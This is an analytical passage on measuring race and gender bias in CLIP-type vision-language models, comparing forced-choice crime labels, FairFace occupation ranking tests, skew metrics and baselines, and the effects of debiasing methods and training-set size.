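When the list had no "white" label, White faces were no longer the most likely to be labeled "criminal". In a ViT-L/14 model trained on two billion image-text pairs, "criminal" was the top label for 77% of Black men, 71% of Latino men, 61% of White men and 29% of Asian men. In all six combinations of model and training set that Birhane and colleagues chart, Black men received the label more often than White men, and Black women more often than White women.

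I think this is the best support for the weak-label explanation, but it is not a clean test because the models, their training data and the photographs all differed from those of 2021. A direct test would run the original model on the same FairFace images and remove only the race labels.

Even with the simpler list, it is unclear how strong the association is. The same ViT-L/14 design trained on 400 million pairs gave "criminal" to only 12% of Black men. Birhane and colleagues also warn that choosing other labels, or even replacing "human being" with a synonym, could easily reverse their results.

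### Similar accuracy, very different labels

CLIP's gender accuracy was at least 95.9% in every race group, so it showed none of these problems. The best and worst groups were 2.1 percentage points apart, compared with 23.6 points for the crime labels.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. To classify a woman's gender correctly, the model only has to place her face closer to a label for women than to one for men. The face's closeness to "thief" doesn't affect this result, because "thief" is not one of the gender labels.

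In *DataComp*'s blurred-face model, the two measures even gave opposite results for Black faces. The model identified the gender of Black men correctly 79.3% of the time, the lowest figure for any combination of race and gender, but it gave crime labels to 4.4% of Black faces, the lowest rate for any race.

### The occupation test used other photographs

In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues also tested occupation labels, but they used official photographs of members of the US Congress instead of FairFace and compared men with women instead of comparing races. One of their label lists had 300 occupations. They counted every label whose probability passed a threshold, whereas the FairFace test counted only the top label.

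With a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included the correct labels "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. That threshold is very low, since each label would get about 0.33% if CLIP spread its probability evenly across 300 labels. The test therefore picked up weak associations that a count of top labels would have missed.

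A second list combined the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three words for people who present television or news.

These results say nothing about race and occupation.

### Fewer rival labels

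Other researchers have tried to make the choice easier to interpret by shortening the list. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) has models choose between two labels at a time. For race, the pairs include "gorilla" and "person", "drug dealer" and "pedestrian", and "engineer" and "chef". The model can't choose a race label instead, but each result still depends on the pairing. If a model picks "engineer" more often for one group, it may link that group strongly with engineers or only weakly with chefs.

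Hausladen and colleagues subtract a face's similarity with "a photo of a person" from its similarity with "a photo of a friendly person". They did this because some groups scored higher than others even on the neutral sentence. Among their computer-generated faces, Asian women had the highest similarity with that sentence and Black men the lowest. The subtraction is close to a choice between two labels, but it also measures the gap between the two similarities.

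Berg and colleagues used forced choice as an extra test and based their main results on ranking, where a face is not left out of the count when another label scores higher.

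## How faces are ranked for an occupation and the skew is scored

A ranking test sorts every face in the pool by how well it matches one occupation at a time, so a weak race label can't distort the result. Researchers have to reduce each ranked list to a number before they can compare occupations or models. They have several formulas for this, and the same list can look badly skewed under one formula and nearly even under another.

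### From an occupation to 100 faces

Siddiqui and colleagues tested healthcare jobs and Hamidieh and colleagues a much wider vocabulary, but they followed nearly the same procedure:

1. Choose a list of occupations.
2. Put each one into a neutral sentence, such as "Photo of a dentist", that mentions no race, gender, age, clothing or equipment.
3. Use the model's text encoder to turn the sentence into an embedding, and its image encoder to do the same for every face.
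4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the sentence and each face, and sort the faces from highest to lowest.
5. Keep the top 100.
6. Count how many of the 100 belong to each race group, using FairFace's labels.

Researchers embed the faces once per model, which is the slow step. Each additional occupation needs only one more sentence, so testing hundreds of words adds little computation.

A neutral sentence doesn't help if the occupation's name is gendered. In one model, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the occupation most closely associated with men was "delivery man" and the one most closely associated with women was "princess". Neither result is much evidence of stereotyping. Phrasing can also affect the ranking, so Berg and colleagues averaged their results over several sentence patterns when they tested adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy".

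### Turning the counts into a score

In the surgeon test, Indian faces took 32.5% of the average top 100 and Middle Eastern faces 5.5%. The simplest score divides a group's share of the results, p, by the share expected if race made no difference, q:

$$r_g = \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

With seven equal groups, q is 1/7, or about 14.3%. Indian faces get a ratio of 2.28 and Middle Eastern faces 0.39. The drawback is that the ratio can reach 7 for a favoured group but stays between 0 and 1 for a disfavoured one.

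A logarithm removes this asymmetry. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used one to check whether recruiters' searches on LinkedIn returned a representative mix of candidates. They define the skew of a group among the first k results, and then take the largest and smallest values over all groups:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}, \qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k = \max_g \text{Skew}_g@k, \qquad \text{MinSkew}@k = \min_g \text{Skew}_g@k$$

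A group with twice its expected share has a skew of 0.69, and a group with half its expected share has a skew of −0.69. In one of the paper's examples, men make up 40% of qualified candidates and 20% of the top 100. The paper gives the skew as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm is −0.69. For the surgeon shares, Indian faces give the MaxSkew of 0.82 and Middle Eastern faces give the MinSkew of −0.95.

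Berg and colleagues brought MaxSkew from recruitment to FairFace, and Girrbach and colleagues list several later papers that adopted it. The name now covers several formulas. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* takes the largest deviation in either direction, so the surgeon shares would score 0.95 instead of 0.82. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) defines "Max Skew" as the relative difference between two groups' average cosine similarities, averaged over all pairs of groups, and doesn't count retrieved faces. By that formula, average similarities of 0.234 for one group and 0.226 for another would score less than 0.04, which isn't comparable to a MaxSkew of 0.82.

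MaxSkew also has a different maximum for each attribute. If one group fills every place, the score is ln 2 (0.69) for two genders and ln 7 (1.95) for seven races. Berg and colleagues report 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race in one CLIP model, and describe the racial bias as more than twice the gender bias. But as a share of the maximum, the gender score is slightly higher, at 34% compared with 28% for race.

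Other scores combine all the groups. Hamidieh and colleagues use normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the results are spread:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\ln 7}\sum_{g=1}^{7} p_g \ln p_g$$

An even spread scores 1, and 100 faces from one group score 0. The surgeon shares score 0.92.

Siddiqui and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the shares lie from a baseline b, here 1/7 for every race. It compares both with their midpoint m:

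$$\text{JS}(p,b) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{m_g} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_g b_g \ln\frac{b_g}{m_g}, \qquad m_g = \frac{p_g+b_g}{2}$$

The surgeon shares score 0.037. Siddiqui and colleagues give the maximum as ln 2, or 0.693, but a list can reach that only if it shares no group with the baseline. An even baseline includes every group, so the real maximum is about 0.48 for seven races, 0.32 for their three age groups and 0.22 for two genders, which is what a list of 100 women would score. Comparing the heights of their bars for race, age and gender is therefore misleading.

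Indian faces have 2.3 times an equal share, yet the entropy of 0.92 out of 1 and the divergence of 0.037 both suggest a mild skew. Both formulas average over the groups and change very little near an even split. If one group took half the places and the other six shared the rest equally, the normalised entropy would still be 0.82. If a model never returned a Middle Eastern face and treated the other six groups equally, it would be 0.92, the same as for the surgeon shares. MaxSkew would be only 0.15 in that case, because no remaining group would have much more than its expected share. MinSkew would show the missing group, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Publishing the seven shares is the best protection against skews that a single score can hide.

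Averaging the four models before scoring hides some of the skew as well. Two models that returned 60 and 5 Indian faces would also average 32.5. With entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the averaged list never scores as more skewed than the separate lists do on average, and it usually scores as less skewed.

None of these scores depends on the order of the faces within the top 100. Geyik and colleagues also define one that does, the normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL:

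$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g p_g^{(i)}\ln\frac{p_g^{(i)}}{q_g}$$

Here p⁽ⁱ⁾ gives each group's share of the first i faces, n is the length of the list, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i+1). The weight is 1 for the first place and 0.15 for the hundredth, so skew near the top counts for more. A list that favours men gets the same score as one that favours women by the same amount. The score is never zero, because the first face always belongs to a single group.

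### A score that uses every face

Hamidieh and colleagues also calculate a score, C-ASC, from the similarities themselves. For a caption c and a group G it is

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in G}\, d(c,x) - \text{mean}_{x\notin G}\, d(c,x)}{\text{std}_{x\in D}\, d(c,x)}$$

where d is the cosine similarity and D is the whole pool of faces. Suppose that a group's average similarity with "a photo of a surgeon" is 0.230, everyone else's is 0.225, and the standard deviation across all faces is 0.020. The C-ASC is then 0.005/0.020, or 0.25. The division matters because a gap of 0.005 means little without knowing how much faces vary anyway. The published surgeon shares can't supply a C-ASC, since they record only who reached the top 100.

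Hamidieh and colleagues based C-ASC on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers first used to find stereotypes in language models. Berg and colleagues tried a version of WEAT for gender on FairFace but rejected it, finding MaxSkew and NDKL more stable. Small changes in wording could flip the sign of the WEAT result, and the result on FairFace had the opposite sign to the one on the UTKFace face dataset. C-ASC may not share this weakness, because it does not compare two sets of words across two groups as their version did, but the finding is still a good reason to try several wordings before trusting a C-ASC score.

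### How a small lead fills the top 100

By a common convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a standardised difference of about 0.2 is small, but it can look large when only the 100 top-ranked faces are counted.

If similarities with "surgeon" follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every race group, and one group's average is 0.25 standard deviations above that of the other six, a random face from that group would outscore a random face from another group 57% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

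The top 100 of FairFace's 86,744 training images make up 0.12% of the set, and in a normal distribution the cut-off for that fraction lies 3.04 standard deviations above the average. For the group whose average score is 0.25 standard deviations higher, the cut-off is only 2.79 standard deviations above its own average, and 0.27% of its faces pass. Its faces are therefore 2.2 times as likely to pass as the other group's, even though the two distributions mostly overlap. The difference is this large because a normal distribution thins out proportionally faster further from its average.

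The effect weakens as the list gets longer. The table shows the same lead of 0.25 standard deviations at four cut-offs, assuming seven groups of equal size and adjusting each cut-off to keep the right number of faces:

| Faces kept | Fraction of the pool | Share of the group with the lead | MaxSkew |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of any pool | 50% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 of 10,954 | 9.1% | 20% | 0.36 |
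| 100 of 10,954 | 0.9% | 24% | 0.53 |
| 100 of 86,744 | 0.12% | 27% | 0.65 |

The model is equally biased in every row. Berg and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 10,954 validation images, while Hamidieh and colleagues kept 100 of the training images, so MaxSkew values from the two set-ups would not be comparable. *DeAR* (2023), which presents a method for reducing bias, allowed for this by keeping 1,000 faces from FairFace but 100 from a smaller dataset, so that the fractions kept roughly matched.

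Siddiqui and colleagues do not state which part of FairFace they used. If the other six groups had the same distribution of scores, Indian faces would need an average score 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher to make up 32.5% of the top 100, depending on the size of the pool. A random Indian face would then score higher than a random face from another group about 60% of the time. The surgeon result therefore does not show that these models see most Indian faces as surgeons.

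A group can also be overrepresented at the top of the ranking without a higher average. If it has the same average as the other groups but a 10% larger spread, its faces are about 2.4 times as likely to pass the 0.12% cut-off, even though its C-ASC would be zero. It would also be overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, which nobody examines.

The top 100 is still a reasonable test, because people who use image search see only the first results, and a small average lead can do harm if it fills those results with one group. Geyik and colleagues suggest choosing k to match what users see, such as 25 for a search engine with 25 results per page. But a claim about how a model treats a whole group also needs the average difference.

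### How much skew chance could produce

If a model ignored race and the 100 faces were independent random draws, the standard deviation of one group's count would be

$$\sqrt{k\,q\,(1-q)} = \sqrt{100\times\tfrac{1}{7}\times\tfrac{6}{7}} \approx 3.5$$

This gives the range of 7 to 21 for most counts. When a study tests many occupations, some counts are likely to fall outside that range by luck. With 33 occupations and seven races, each model has 231 counts, and about seven of them would do so.

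Some group also has to come first. In a random list of 100, the largest of seven equal groups would typically have 19 or 20 faces, so a "leading race" with 19 faces means very little. The scores have a similar floor:

| Score | Perfectly even | Typical random list | Surgeon shares | All from one group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MaxSkew@100 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.95 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0 |
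| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.48 |

Compared with a random list, 0.037 no longer looks so mild, since it is nearly five times what luck would typically produce.

Chance matters more when the results are split into smaller groups. With seven races and two genders, each of the 14 groups should have about seven faces in the top 100, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so any count from 2 to 12 is unremarkable. But counting race alone can miss imbalances. Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* that results can be balanced on race and on gender but not on the combination of the two. For example, a top 100 could include the right number of Indian faces and of women, but no Indian women.

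A chi-squared test can judge all seven counts together. It squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. If the surgeon shares came from a single list of 100, the total would be 34. Independent draws from equal groups would reach that total about once in 150,000 tries. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024) introduces a bias score inspired by such tests. The score's developers created synthetic images for two of their settings because they found no existing dataset that allowed statistically significant comparisons between subgroups.

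The figure of one in 150,000 greatly overstates how certain the result is, because the faces in a top 100 are not independent draws. They rank highly because they share whatever features the model links with "surgeon". Running the test again with the same model and photographs would return the same 100 faces, so it would not show how much the result depends on chance.

Some faces may also come from the same photograph or the same person's album. Kärkkäinen and Joo detected faces in Flickr images without preselecting them, and describe no limit on how many faces could come from one source. A group portrait of hospital colleagues could supply several people of the same race, with the same lighting and similar collars. If one of them ranks high, the others probably will too.

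Suppose, as an extreme case, that the top 100 consisted of 25 clusters of four faces, each cluster from a single race. There would be only 25 independent draws, so the standard deviation of a group's count would double to 7, and most counts would fall between 0 and 28. The Indian average of 32.5 would still stand out, but the low Black and Middle Eastern averages would not. It is hard to check how much clustering there is because FairFace's published records don't include the photographers' names.

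Averaging over four models reduces this problem, but by less than averaging over four independent lists, which would halve the standard deviation. The four models rank the same photographs, and they come in two pairs, with both models in a pair trained on the same data, so they are likely to share some quirks.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give another reason not to generalise from a small cluster of similar images. They grouped 4,614 photographs of people by the similarity of their embeddings, then compared the biases of 29 CLIP models on the whole set and on each group. They scored bias by how unevenly a model found the right captions for people of different genders or skin tones. The fourth least gender-biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Watermarked photographs were the only group where a model's bias reliably correlated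 with its bias on the whole set. They did not study the top 100 faces for an occupation, but such a list is also a small and unusual part of a dataset.

### What the shares should be compared with

Every score based on shares needs an expected share q. Researchers have used three baselines for q, and the choice can change which group appears most underrepresented.

Siddiqui and colleagues use equal shares, as does *They're All Doctors* (2024), which treats a uniform distribution as the fair result. One argument for equal shares is the principle of indifference. Another is that an organisation choosing pictures of scientists for a recruitment campaign, for example, may want to show people of every race, whatever the proportions in the photo library. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* calls this goal diversity and distinguishes it from independence,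 which means that a person's race should not affect their chance of selection.

Independence requires a different baseline, the composition of the probe set. Ramos and colleagues use this baseline to measure MaxSkew on FairFace, and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline for another photo collection.

The two baselines would agree on a perfectly balanced set, but FairFace's public release is only roughly balanced:

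| Perceived race | Share of top 100 | Ratio to an equal share | Share of release | Ratio to release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indian | 32.5% | 2.28 | 14.2% | 2.30 |
| Latino | 17.5% | 1.23 | 15.3% | 1.14 |
| Southeast Asian | 13.5% | 0.95 | 12.5% | 1.08 |
| White | 12.75% | 0.89 | 19.1% | 0.67 |
| East Asian | 11.5% | 0.81 | 14.2% | 0.81 |
| Black | 6.75% | 0.47 | 14.1% | 0.48 |
| Middle Eastern | 5.5% | 0.39 | 10.7% | 0.52 |

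The Indian result hardly changes. White faces had looked only slightly underrepresented, but they have a third fewer places than expected. Southeast Asian faces go from just below their expected share to just above it. Black faces are now the most underrepresented group, rather than Middle Eastern faces, because FairFace had fewer Middle Eastern faces to begin with.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* uses Skew with equal shares for diversity. For independence it uses a score called demographic disparity:

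$$\text{DDP} = \max_{i,j}\left|\left(\frac{K_i}{K}-\frac{Z_i-K_i}{Z-K}\right)-\left(\frac{K_j}{K}-\frac{Z_j-K_j}{Z-K}\right)\right|$$

K is the number of faces retrieved, Z is the number in the pool, and a subscript marks the faces from one group. Each bracket is a group's share of the retrieved faces minus its share of the faces not retrieved. On the full release, the formula gives 0.26 for "surgeon", the gap between Indian and Black faces. Skew with equal shares would highlight Middle Eastern faces instead.

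An equal-share baseline can also make a model look biased when it isn't. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) measured MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace's validation images against equal shares. White faces make up 19% of those images, so a model that ignored race would score about 0.29 on average. A method that reduced the score to zero would have to make the model favour the smaller groups.

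The problem is much worse for age. Siddiqui and colleagues expect a third of the results to be "adult", meaning aged 20 to 49, but at least 52% of the released faces are in that range. A model that ignored age would therefore appear to favour adults. This probably explains part of their finding that age bias was the strongest of the three.

The probe set's composition is the better baseline for testing whether a model links a word with race, because it is the result expected from a model with no such link. Hamidieh and colleagues do not correct for this composition. The omission has little effect on race entropy, since the composition of the full release itself scores 0.99, but it can mislead anyone comparing White with Middle Eastern faces. Drawing the same number of faces from each group before the test makes the two baselines identical, which removes the need to choose between them.

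Workforce statistics are the third option. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Kay and others, who found that women made up 10% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" but 28% of chief executives in the United States. Comparing these two figures shows that the search results exaggerated the profession's gender imbalance rather than just reflecting it, which a comparison with an even split couldn't show.

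Geyik and colleagues made a similar choice at LinkedIn, where they based the expected gender mix on the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. When they reordered the results to match it, the proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. They could do this because LinkedIn had data on who met the criteria, whereas FairFace has no qualified group to compare with.

Workforce figures are also difficult to use because they differ between countries and few would be broken down by FairFace's seven races. They can also reflect past discrimination, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that results matched to a biased reference population will reproduce its bias. Berg and colleagues accept that some associations are legitimate, such as more men for "19th century dockworker", but they consider choosing a desired distribution a normative question that depends on context.

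Comparing a balanced set of faces with raw workforce shares is also mathematically flawed. Suppose White people make up 60% of a country's population and 60% of its surgeons. They are then no more likely than anyone else to be surgeons, so their expected share in a pool balanced across seven groups is one-seventh, not 60%. To correct the workforce baseline, a researcher would have to divide each group's share of the profession by its share of the population.

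Even then, a ranking wouldn't reproduce the resulting proportions. A model might score each face only by the true proportion of surgeons in that person's race group. If that proportion were 0.3% in one group and 0.2% in all the others, every face from the first group would rank above every other face, and that group would fill all 100 places.

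## What ranking tests have found about race and occupation

Two studies have ranked FairFace images against long lists of jobs. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a very wide vocabulary in 2024, and Siddiqui and colleagues focused on healthcare in 2025. Both found race skew in all the models they tested, but the top-ranked race often differed between models, even for the same job and photographs.

### A vocabulary of 374 words

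Hamidieh and colleagues compiled a list of 374 words called So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy). It covers topics including occupations, crime, health, education, politics, religion, behaviour and appearance. They took many of the words from earlier studies of bias and used GPT-3.5 to generate more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. More than 160 of the words are occupations, such as "attorney" and "juggler".

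They ran the list on four models:

- OpenAI's original CLIP, in the version ViT-B/32.
- OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. OpenCLIP is a public project that trains CLIP-type models on open data, in this case LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web.
- FaceCLIP, a ViT-B/16 model trained on the face images in a similar collection.
- DebiasCLIP, a ViT-B/16 model that Berg and colleagues had trained further to weaken its gender associations.

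The letter in these names gives the size of the image encoder (B for base, L for large, H for huge), and the number gives the width in pixels of the squares the encoder divides a picture into.

For each model, Hamidieh and colleagues averaged the normalised entropy of the top 100 faces over the words in each category. Gender skew was much larger for occupations than for any other category. Race skew was largest for religion, politics and education.

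Some of the skew comes from the meanings of the words. The occupations include gendered terms such as "actress", "waitress" and "policeman", and the religious terms include "hindu" and "buddhist". A model that returned mostly Indian faces for "hindu" would be reflecting where most Hindus live. The ranking of categories is therefore a poor guide to where the model's stereotypes are strongest.

The category averages also hide large skews for some occupations. When Hamidieh and colleagues gave OpenCLIP the phrase "a photo of a homemaker", more than half of the top 100 faces were Indian women, who make up about 7% of FairFace's public release. The model returned mainly Indian men for "farmer" and White men for "CEO", and it matched "maid" more often with women of colour.

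They also used C-ASC, the score based on every face in the pool, to find the occupation most closely associated with each race in OpenCLIP. They published the results for five of the seven groups:

| Perceived race | Occupation with the highest score | C-ASC |
|---|---|---:|
| White | Attorney | 0.87 |
| East Asian | Pianist | 0.50 |
| Black | Porter | 0.48 |
| Middle Eastern | Historian | 0.44 |
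| Latino | Counselor | 0.25 |

Every group has a highest-scoring occupation, even if the association is weak, so the size of the score matters more than which occupation ranks first. In OpenCLIP, assuming normal distributions with equal spread, a random White face would outscore a random face of another race for "attorney" about 74% of the time, which is a strong association. The equivalent figure for Latino faces and "counselor" is about 57%, which is a slight association even though "counselor" scores highest for Latino faces among more than 160 occupations.

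For comparison, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces, higher than any occupation in the table.

### A model debiased for gender

DebiasCLIP had the least gender skew of the four models, as intended, but the most race skew. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing bias on one attribute can significantly increase it on another. They compared DebiasCLIP with the original CLIP on a few words that CLIP associated with men. The gap between men and women had narrowed mainly for White faces. CLIP had matched "ambitious" and "rich" more closely with East Asian faces than with White ones, but DebiasCLIP shifted both words towards White faces. It also associated "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men even more strongly than CLIP did.

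This comparison has a weakness, because DebiasCLIP is based on ViT-B/16 while the original CLIP in the study is ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained both on the same data, but they rank faces differently. In the healthcare study, Indian faces came first for 18 of the 33 roles with ViT-B/16 and for 14 with ViT-B/32. Some of DebiasCLIP's race skew may therefore have been present before debiasing. Testing ViT-B/16 before and after debiasing would show how much skew the process added.

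Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, did make before-and-after comparisons, but with crime-related labels instead of occupations. They compared how often a model gave such a label to each of two groups and divided the difference by the lower rate, so a gap of 1 means one group's rate is twice the other's. For race, they averaged the gaps over all pairs of groups.

One of the treatments they tried, Bias Prompts, removes directions linked with gender or race from the text embeddings. These are its results on FairFace for three models, each trained on 400 million pairs:

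| Model | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Race gap before | Race gap after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 1.81 | 2.95 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.18 | 0.12 | 2.76 | 4.31 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 5.28 | 0.98 |

In all three models, one gap shrank and the other grew. This supports the general warning from Hamidieh and colleagues, although their own comparison can't show how much race skew the gender treatment caused. The treatment also raised the share of faces that CLIP ViT-B/32 gave crime labels from 8% to 28%. The gap between groups can therefore shrink while the overall number of harmful labels rises.

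### Thirty-three jobs in healthcare

Siddiqui and colleagues chose 33 healthcare roles: 14 kinds of doctor, 13 jobs in nursing, laboratories, therapy and emergency services, and six in hospital administration and support. They tested two CLIP models and two OpenCLIP models, and published the average composition of the top 100 across the four. The table shows eight of the roles, as percentages:

| Role | Indian | Black | White | Latino | Women |
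|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General practitioner | 36.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 19.75 | 44 |
| Psychiatrist | 17.5 | 3.5 | 28 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Nurse | 16.75 | 20.75 | 10.5 | 23.75 | 95.75 |
| Midwife | 19.25 | 38.75 | 6.75 | 13.25 | 94.25 |
| Speech therapist | 14.5 | 7.75 | 29.75 | 17.25 | 79.5 |
| Ambulance driver | 30.75 | 5.75 | 13.5 | 10.25 | 9 |
| Ward attendant | 31.75 | 23.25 | 5 | 13 | 73.25 |
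| Medical records clerk | 5.5 | 19 | 13.25 | 18.25 | 72.5 |

On average, Indian faces came first for 21 of the 33 roles, including every kind of doctor except psychiatrists. White and Latino faces each came first for four roles, and Middle Eastern faces for none.

Siddiqui and colleagues write that their results "confirm these broader patterns" from earlier research, which include matching high-status jobs with White men. Their figures for gender mostly fit this, with men in the majority for 11 of the 14 kinds of doctor, but their figures for race do not. White faces averaged about 16% of the top 100 for doctors, close to an equal share and below their 19% share of the FairFace release, while Indian faces averaged 29%.

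Indian faces also came first for ambulance drivers and ward attendants, with a share of the top 100 nearly as high as for surgeons. A stereotype about doctors can't explain these results, although a model could plausibly have learned one from web pictures, since Indian doctors are familiar figures in British and American hospitals.

The results for Black faces fit a familiar stereotype much better. Black faces averaged 7% of the top 100 for doctors, half an equal share, and fell below an equal share for all 14 specialties. They made up about 21% for nurses and nursing assistants, 23% for ward attendants and 39% for midwives, the largest share for any race in any role. These averages could hide differences between the four models, but none of the models gave Black faces an equal share for dermatologists or psychiatrists. Black faces averaged 3.25 of the top 100 for dermatologists and 3.5 for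 psychiatrists, which means totals of 13 and 14 across all four models, while an equal share in just one model would be about 14.3.

### How far the models agree

The averages make the lead for Indian faces look more general than it was:

| Model | Training pairs | Roles led by Indian faces | Average share of men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 18 of 33 | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 14 of 33 | 52.4% |
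| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 28 of 33 | 63.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 9 of 33 | 39.0% |

In OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, Latino faces came first for 12 of the 33 roles, Indian faces for nine and Black faces for seven. In the other OpenCLIP model, which was trained on the same collection, Indian faces came first for 28 roles, so the leading race differed between the two models for at least 19 roles.

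For occupational therapists, radiology technicians and hospital cleaners, each of the four models ranked a different race first. If each model picked its top race at random from seven, this would happen about 35% of the time for any one occupation. The average shares for occupational therapists are also fairly even, ranging from 11% to 16.75%. These averages could come from nearly even lists in each model, in which case the top race hardly matters, or from strong skews that cancelled out.

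Gender was more stable for jobs with a strong stereotype. Men made up between 1% and 10% of the faces for "nurse" in every model, and between 88% and 95% for "ambulance driver". For other jobs, the share of men varied widely between models. For "dermatologists", it was 78% in CLIP ViT-B/16 and 81% in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, but 24% and 13% in the other two. Both race and gender results were therefore unstable, but no role in the study had a leading race as consistent as the leading gender for nurses.

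*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* offers a possible reason. It examined 43 CLIP models for impressions people form from faces, such as trustworthiness. The more widely people in a society shared an impression, the more strongly the models reflected it. Most people have encountered the idea that nurses are women, while few have a fixed idea of an occupational therapist's race. If the same pattern holds for jobs, models trained on different data should agree on the gender they associate with nurses but differ on the race they associate with occupational therapists. This extrapolates from facial impressions to occupations, but it fits the healthcare results reasonably well.

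One general lean towards Indian faces for medical words could produce most of the 28 roles that Indian faces led in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, so these should not count as 28 separate stereotypes either. "Surgeon", "orthopedic surgeon" and "cardiologist" are close in meaning, so a CLIP-type model gives them similar embeddings and tends to rank the same faces highly for all of them. Subtracting the results for a neutral phrase such as "photo of a person" would show how much of the lean is specific to a job, but neither study does this. A neutral medical phrase, such as "photo of a hospital worker", would be a useful second control.

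The two studies share two models, CLIP ViT-B/32 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the OpenCLIP model had the least race skew of the four they tested. Siddiqui and colleagues found that its leading race varied more across jobs than that of the other three models they tested. These findings are compatible, but a model whose leading race varies across jobs could still be very skewed for each job.

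For the same OpenCLIP model, the direction of race skew also depends on the words tested. The model returned few Black or Latino faces for almost all the behaviour words in So-B-IT, such as "calm" and "ambitious", but in the healthcare test, Black or Latino faces came first for 19 of the 33 roles. Results can't be generalised from one set of words to the model's overall treatment of a race, or from one model to all CLIP-type models.

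### Are the associations "intrinsic"?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the disparities between models suggest the associations are "intrinsic to VLMs" (vision-language models), because their prompts were neutral and FairFace is balanced. This argument is partly sound. All four models ranked the same photographs against the same phrases, so when two models return faces of different races, the difference must come from the models.

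The argument doesn't work for patterns that the models share. If Indian people in FairFace happened to wear collared shirts more often, all four models might rank them higher for medical jobs, so comparing the models can't rule out this kind of cause. The comparison is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence about why Indian faces came first so often.

Testing the same models on other photographs would help separate the two explanations. Al Sahili and colleagues did this for crime labels, using FairFace and PATA, which has 4,934 images of people in 24 kinds of scene. CLIP ViT-L/14 had the largest race gap of six models on FairFace, at 5.28, but the third smallest on PATA, at 1.54. The gap for CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 1.81 on FairFace to 3.59 on PATA.

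PATA has five race groups where FairFace has seven, and its images show people's surroundings. The gap score is also volatile when labels are rare. For example, if one group gets a crime label 3% of the time and another 0.5%, the gap is 5. Still, the order of the models should not change this much if the size of a race gap were a fixed property of a model. A skew measured on FairFace therefore depends on the photographs and words used as well as the model.

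In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) use "intrinsic" to mean bias in the encoders themselves, not bias caused by the design of CLIP-type models. They studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the training data predicts this bias, which is evidence against design being the only cause. But the two OpenCLIP models in the healthcare study were trained on the same collection and often gave different results for race, so the data can't determine everything. The size of the encoder, the details of training and the random starting point could each matter.

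### Do larger training sets increase race skew?

Training on more images can make a model rely more on stereotypes. The best-known evidence for this comes from the Chicago Face Database, not FairFace. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an early audit by Birhane's group, compared two OpenCLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B. It repeated the forced-choice test from the CLIP paper and found that the model trained on more data labelled Black faces "criminal" more often. In the group's 2024 paper, the rate for Black men was 12% with LAION-400M and 77% with LAION-2B.

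Al Sahili and colleagues made the same comparison on FairFace and PATA, with two sizes of encoder. They report that race skew rose with the larger training set and call the direction "uniform". Their own figures for crime labels are less tidy:

| Face set | Image encoder | Race gap, 400 million pairs | Race gap, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
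| PATA | ViT-B/32 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
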